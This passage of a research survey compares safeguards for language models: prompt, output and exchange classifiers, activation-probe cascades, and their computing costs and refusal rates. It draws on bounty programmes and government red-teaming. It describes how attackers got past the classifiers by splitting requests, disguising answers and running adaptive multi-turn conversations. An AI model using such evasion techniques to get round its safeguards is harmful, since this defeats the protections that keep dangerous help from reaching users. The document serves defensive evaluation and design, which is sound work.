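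The bounty's stricter prototype may not have been stronger, even though attackers found no universal jailbreaks in the bounty and one in the demonstration. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would produce none about 28% of the time. The two tests also used different questions and standards for success.

### Disguised answers and split requests

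In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two general weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless material, so that the prompt classifier didn't recognise the request. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

Government testers had found similar problems. Teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built universal jailbreaks by disguising and splitting material, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters.

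These methods can reduce the quality of the model's answers because they make its task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

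Both attacks combined splitting with disguise, so we can't attribute the drop to disguise alone. Neither used disguise that a reader can understand only with the prompt, so the scores don't show how much of the model's advantage an attacker would lose by using it. The two attacks preserved different amounts of that advantage, and if one method preserves half, a patient attacker may find another that preserves more.

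### Reading the response with the request

In response, Cunningham and colleagues adopted an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt before the model starts and then rechecks the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. Besides disguised answers, it can catch many requests split into pieces, because the model tends to put the pieces back together when it answers.

The researchers ran a new bounty programme with eight questions and counted a serious breach whenever a method got answers to more than five, with half the detail the unrestricted model gave. They later tested two systems that needed less compute and also read the full exchange. One used a small exchange classifier to decide which cases a larger one should review. The other replaced the small classifier with the probe, then combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

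| System | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe and exchange classifier in a cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half compared with the other of the first two systems. The breach rate fell by 53%, but the two systems had only 15 breaches between them, so the difference could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries and had two of the breaches. If both systems were equally secure, each breach would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and it would have had two or fewer about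 25% of the time.

The three systems that read exchanges had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries between them. If they were no more secure than the separate classifiers, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is better evidence, but it assumes that the breaches were independent, and one skilled attacker may have found several. For the last two systems, the researchers also used newer classifiers and changed the rewards and half of the questions.

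Even the first two systems differed in more than whether the classifier saw the prompt. The old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may have come from the exchange classifier's size. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little, because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends largely on the strength of its classifiers.

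Attackers also needed more time against the exchange classifier, though this comparison rests on even fewer cases. Four of the 13 methods that breached the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one method did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

No participant in the bounty programme found a method for getting fully detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two exchange classifiers. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a better-equipped group may do more.

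Red teams spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe. Their one serious breach took 30 hours to find and did not extend to all eight questions. Tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges suggest why the combination works well. The probe agreed less closely with the larger classifier than the small classifier did, so it was more likely to catch what the larger one missed. Combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two text classifiers. For these systems, adding a check that uses different evidence seems more valuable than checking the same text twice.

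### Government red teams

UK AISI tests models from several companies and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

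Increasing the time needed for a jailbreak from minutes to hours would stop many casual users, but not a determined group. The protection can also be narrow, since a classifier trained on rules about biological weapons may not stop a request for a phishing email. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the improvement in safeguards to companies' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

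In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%. The attack took months to develop, and running it cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries. UK AISI believes it was the first fully automated attack to succeed against these classifiers. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help.

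UK AISI also found it much easier to get past the protected model's own refusals than past the classifiers. This fits the results of Anthropic's bounty, where classifiers lowered attack success far more than safety training did. To defend against attacks that need so many queries, UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of relying on checks of single interactions.

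The time needed to find a jailbreak still varies between systems and tests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, says that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. None of these government results separates prompt checks from output checks, and each reflects the whole system, including the model's training.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

Effort is hard to compare across companies when testers use different methods on each. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI therefore ran the same 1,500 attacks on models from four companies in June and July 2026. They made 1,000 of the attacks by combining 67 known techniques at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

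They tested each attack on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. To save money, they first tried it on eight requests in each area and continued only in areas where it worked on at least half. It then had to work on at least half of another 24 requests, and finally on at least 75% of a full set of 72. An attack that passed all three stages in at least one area counted as universal. The table shows the newest model they tested from each company.

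| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Of the 500 expert attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5, and none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The automated graders probably undercounted successes, because in a check against human labels they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. These errors are far too small to explain the differences between companies.

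Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and mention Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's multilayered safeguards. They recommend independent prompt and output filters, along with monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity. They warn that attackers can often get past text filters by disguising what they write. But they tested complete products from outside, so they can't tell how much protection came from an output check, a prompt check or the model's training.

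As in UK AISI's tests, protection varied by subject. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological harm on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found at least about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

The zeros also cover only static attacks, which don't change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but UK AISI's testers, who could adapt their approach, had broken that model within six hours a few months earlier. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in between, and the two groups may have asked about different subjects.

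### Conversations that adapt

Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive multi-turn attacks. The fixed attacks used 600 ready-made prompts from ActorAttack. The adaptive attacks used X-Teaming, in which language models plan a conversation for each of 100 harmful instructions and revise it based on the target's responses. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B with various guards.

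| Guard | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 91 |
| Llama Guard, before generation | 22.0 | 91 |
| Llama Guard, after generation | 22.3 | 96 |
| WildGuard, before generation | 15.0 | 96 |
| WildGuard, after generation | 14.8 | 95 |
| GuardReasoner, before generation | 14.3 | 92 |
| GuardReasoner, after generation | 10.7 | 95 |
| GradientCuff | 11.8 | 64 |

The better guards cut the success rate of the fixed prompts by a third to a half. But the three guards that Wang and colleagues tested in both positions made no useful difference against the adaptive attack in either position. The small increases above 91% are probably noise, since each figure comes from only 100 instructions and the attack runs differently each time. X-Teaming succeeded 85% to 97% of the time against every guard in the study except GradientCuff, including several not shown here.

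GradientCuff tries to detect attacks by measuring how small changes to the prompt affect the model's tendency to refuse. It let through nearly two-thirds of the adaptive attacks, and it wrongly flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions in one test set, more than any other guard.

Before generation, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner passed between 96% and 100% of the prompts in these conversations. After generation, they checked the response as well as the prompt but still missed nearly all of the harmful responses, so checking both is not enough by itself.

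Anthropic's classifiers did much better against gradual conversations. Some participants in the first bounty programme tried this approach, and none found a universal jailbreak. The results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted each instruction separately, while the bounty required one method to work on all ten questions. Anthropic's classifiers also covered a narrow range of subjects and were trained on multi-turn attacks, while the open guards had to recognise many kinds of harm in conversations unlike most of their training data.

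## What does each kind of check cost, in computing and in wrong refusals?

When a prompt check blocks a request, the operator saves the cost of answering it. An output check needs something to examine, so the operator pays to generate even the material that the check then blocks. Let c_p be the cost of checking a prompt, c_g the cost of generating a response and c_o the cost of checking that response. If the prompt check blocks a share b of requests, the average cost per request is

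c_p + (1 − b)(c_g + c_o).

Suppose generation takes 100 units of compute (c_g), the output check takes 1 (c_o) and the prompt check takes 0.1 (c_p). A service with only the output check uses 101 units per request. If it adds a prompt check that blocks 1% of requests, it uses 0.1 + 0.99 × 101, or about 100.1. The prompt check reduces total compute whenever the share of requests it blocks, b, is above c_p/(c_g + c_o), which here is about 0.1%. A prompt check that takes little compute can therefore lower the total even if it misses most harmful requests.

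However, a wrong block saves as much computing as a correct one, so by this formula a filter would save the most by blocking everything. If 1% of traffic is harmful, about 91% of the blocks made by the word list in Jin and colleagues' benchmark would be wrong. At that rate, the prompt check in the example would save 91 units per 100 requests and wrongly block 0.91 of them, or 100 units saved per wrong block. As a way to save money, the check is worthwhile only if losing a harmless answer costs the operator less than generating one. Paying customers presumably value an answer at more than that. The formula also overstates the saving when the model would have refused the blocked request anyway, because a short refusal takes less computing than a full answer.

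### How long the checks take

Jin and colleagues timed checks on prompts and on pictures:

| Check | What it reads | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | Prompt | 1 ms |
| Small trained classifiers | Prompt | 17–31 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt | 1,373 ms |
| Classifiers on CLIP embeddings | Picture | 145–207 ms |
| Llava Guard, a vision-language model | Picture | 12,631 ms |

A user wouldn't notice a delay of 31 milliseconds but would probably notice one of more than a second. The slower checks weren't always better. Llava Guard took 64 times as long as Multihead Detector, caught a smaller share of harmful pictures (45% versus 54%) and raised almost as many false alarms.

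Wang and colleagues measured the delay a guard adds by subtracting the model's normal response time from its response time with the guard. Most guards added no more than half a second to harmless requests. The same guard consistently added more delay when it ran after generation than when it ran before. During attacks, some prompt guards shortened the response time, because the model didn't answer the prompts they blocked.

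Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to output guards having to wait for the response, but that can't be the whole explanation because their measure already subtracts the model's response time. An output guard that also reads the prompt has more text to process, and it never avoids the computing needed to generate an answer.

GuardReasoner was slow in both positions because it writes out its reasoning one token at a time, which can take almost as long as writing the answer. When Sharma and colleagues had language models reason about prompts and responses from Claude.ai, the two checks together wrote an average of 483 tokens per exchange, while the answers averaged 607.

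A guard's memory use depends much more on its design than on whether it runs before or after generation, because the operator has to load the same model either way. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner used the most memory in both positions, while SmoothLLM's keyword check used almost none. But SmoothLLM has the model answer several copies of each prompt, so with ten copies, the computing needed for generation in the example would rise from 100 units to 1,000. A keyword check on outputs can therefore require far more computing than a classifier.

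Xin and colleagues also timed filters on 417 conversations from the Crescendo attack. Their table gives 0.028 seconds per sample for Llama Guard, 0.455 for OpenAI's moderation service and 7.22 for the reasoning model o3, but their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds are much more plausible, since a large reasoning model could hardly process a conversation and reply in 7 milliseconds.

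Even in seconds, the figure for Llama Guard is about one-fiftieth of the figure Jin and colleagues give for Llama Guard 3. The versions differ, and the hardware probably does too, so operators should time a guard on their own equipment. Xin and colleagues put the price of o3 at $0.0096 per sample, or $9,600 for a million exchanges.

### What streaming saves and what it leaks

Chatbots normally display an answer while the model is still writing it, so checking only complete answers delays the first words by more than it adds to the total response time. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. Without an output check, the user sees the first words almost immediately. If the service checks only complete answers, the user waits 12 seconds for the first word, plus the time the check takes.

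The operator can avoid this wait by checking the answer in pieces. But if the service shows each piece before checking it, as AWS's asynchronous mode does, the user may see something harmful before the check finishes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) calls this period an "exposure window".

Shorter pieces reduce the wait but give the classifier less context. In the example, checking every token would take 600 decisions, while checking every 20-token sentence would take 30 and delay the first words by only 0.4 seconds plus checking time. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence while the model writes the next, with a small buffer that releases only text that has passed. *SentGuard* argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, which makes verdicts unstable and false alarms frequent.

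*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) instead keeps the token-by-token check and trains the monitor on incomplete text, using 29,000 prompt–response pairs with labels on individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* trains its guard to forecast whether the answer will become harmful, so nobody has to label the exact token where the harm begins.

When a response is streamed, an output classifier may flag it only after the user has seen harmful information. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 attacks on the improved version of their system. The two classifiers blocked 96.7% of the attacks when they could examine complete responses. For attacks that only the output classifier had blocked, the researchers cut each response at the token where streaming would have stopped. They then used a language model to grade these partial responses, and it classified 117 of them (1.17% of all the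 attacks) as already containing harmful information.

The 117 late stops were a small share of all attacks. Another 330 attacks got past both classifiers, though some of those may have produced nothing harmful. Late stops therefore made up at least 26% of the attacks that gave the attacker something harmful (117/447).

Software faults can make the leak worse. The bug in Anthropic's first bounty programme could release 128 tokens after a block, which is about a fifth of an average Claude.ai answer and enough for several steps of a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such bugs that developers need to test the whole system, because a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it doesn't act on its decisions. In their own tests on saved attacks, they count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, so the tests may miss leaks of this kind.

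### Long prompts and short answers

In the opening example, checking a prompt was assumed to take a tenth as much computing as checking a response. In chat, checking the response can take less computing than checking the prompt. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found that prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. A few very long documents may have raised the average for prompts, but the operator has to check those too.

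Sharma and colleagues estimated that their two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they assumed that each token cost the same for either one to read. The output classifier read only 3% of the tokens, so it accounted for about 0.7 percentage points of the increase, and the prompt classifier accounted for the other 23.

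With generation at 100 units, this gives c_p = 23 and c_o = 0.7. The prompt classifier would have to block about 23% of all requests to save as much computing as it uses (23/100.7). No usable service could block that many, so the reason to run this classifier is to stop attacks. The saving in the first example depends on a prompt check that uses almost no computing.

The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads only the response, and reads it once, after it is complete. An exchange classifier also has to process the long prompt, although it can store that work and reuse it as the response grows.

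Image generators are at the opposite extreme, because their prompts are only a sentence or two long and their outputs take longer to check. In Jin and colleagues' tests, even the fastest image checker took almost five times as long as the slowest of the small prompt classifiers.

### Wrong refusals on live traffic

Adding Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. To bring the refusal rate down from the prototype's 44%, the researchers described harmless subjects in much more detail in the classifiers' written rules. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong refusals within fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of multi-turn conversations.

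The 0.38-point increase came from rules about chemical weapons only. Under the bounty programme's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. These figures are averages over all users, but refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would get more of them than a novelist would.

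Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems on cost and on the share of live traffic they refused:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% |

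The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the last, overstates what the new design achieved. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, with separate classifiers, refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before they changed the design. Different traffic, rules and thresholds could all have contributed. The last system refused about a third less than that version but slightly more than the two systems just before it, so the final step saved computing without reducing refusals.

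These figures include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, so the rate of wrong refusals must be lower. At 0.05%, the last system would refuse 500 requests in a million.

### How a cascade saves computing

The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the separate classifiers because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had checked responses. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. If the first stage costs c_1 and passes a share e of exchanges to a second stage that costs c_2, the average cost is

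c_1 + e·c_2.

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what the second classifier would use on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering. Running alone, the new second-stage classifier already used about a third as much compute as the original.

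A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the operator can set the first stage's threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues set it to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming. They could use a weaker model there because the second stage would correct most of its false alarms.

The first stage examined every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the system's computing (0.33/0.43). Reducing the second classifier's computing would have saved little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that needed almost none.

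### How activation probes work

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose its next word. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the same numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful. It needs little extra computing because the model has already done most of the work of interpreting the text.

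The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and adds a constant. It then converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and a constant of −0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities match labelled examples, and leaves the language model unchanged.

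Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

During use, the system keeps a running average of the probe's scores, so it needs to store only one number between tokens. If the newest score counts for half of the average, scores of −2, 6 and −2 give averages of −1, 2.5 and 0.25. With a threshold of 3, the single 6 would not trigger an escalation, but a second 6 instead of the final −2 would raise the average to 4.25 and trigger one.

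In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the exchange classifier's (weighted 0.45). The probe itself uses negligible compute, so the system averages about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report this as an eightfold saving. The saving over the original exchange classifier is about 40-fold. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges end in a refusal (0.05/5.5).

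Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures depend partly on the protected model, because the same check adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their external classifiers did, which is a reason to have a second stage review its decisions. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model.

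### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also runs probes on the versions of Gemini open to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed them, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper covers only prompts and lists model outputs as an important next step.

Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every exchange with an equally capable language model could double the cost of a service. Their best probes were about as accurate as classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When choosing thresholds, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests, because requests for attacks closely resemble requests for valuable defensive work and everyday programming.

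Google's cascade has two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting did better than Flash alone with about one-fiftieth of the computing, which implies that it sent only about 2% of prompts to Flash. In Anthropic's cascade, a high score from the probe always leads to a second check. Google's design skips that check in the clearest cases, but nothing then reviews the probe's mistakes in those cases.

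Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 10 tokens. Each token in the request scores 5, and every other token scores −1. The average score is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would miss the request. A probe that uses the highest single score would find it, but one stray high-scoring token could cause a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

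Long prompts matter in practice because prompts on Claude.ai average 19,323 tokens. Training the probes on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, for similar results. The researchers' methods also did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

The computing a cascade needs also depends on what its first stage looks for. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage detects the subject of a conversation, such as biology, while theirs looks for jailbreak attempts. A subject filter is hard to avoid without changing the subject, but it also escalates ordinary homework questions. A cascade that starts with one therefore uses little computing on a general chat service and much more on a service for biologists.

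### Which combination suits which service

An image generator benefits most from a prompt check that takes little computing, because its prompts are short and every request blocked early saves the computing needed to make a picture. A small classifier is fast enough to run on every prompt. Checking the finished picture with one of the faster image checkers adds about a fifth of a second, so delay is a poor reason to skip that check.

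By contrast, when a chat service's users paste in long documents, a classifier that reads only the responses takes relatively little compute, but attackers can get past it by disguising the answer. If the service runs its own model, a probe can monitor both the document and the answer with almost no extra compute and send doubtful cases to an exchange classifier. This is the best-supported combination for a large developer, since Anthropic and Google have both found that a cascade with a probe takes far less compute than using a language model on everything.

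A company that rents its model usually can't see the activations, so it can't add a probe. It could run a small classifier on prompts and a guard model on each sentence of the response. If the guard model is too slow to check prompts first, the company can run it while the main model writes, as the research defence SelfDefend does. That removes most of the delay, but the main model then does some computing on prompts that end up blocked.

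Some services don't need streaming. A company that summarises thousands of documents overnight, for example, can check each complete response before anyone reads it, which avoids the leaks that occur when a check stops a streamed response too late. It can also use a slow reasoning model, which costs about a cent per exchange, for the small share of cases where a mistake would be serious.

On an offline phone, limited memory and battery life may allow only a word list and a small classifier. A short list of exact strings takes about a millisecond per request, so it is also worth adding to any of the other services.

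When even a partial answer could be dangerous, the operator should hold back each piece of text until the check has finished. Users will see the answer slightly later, but a correctly flagged passage won't reach them. The operator can limit this delay to the few conversations already marked as suspicious by a first check that uses little computing.
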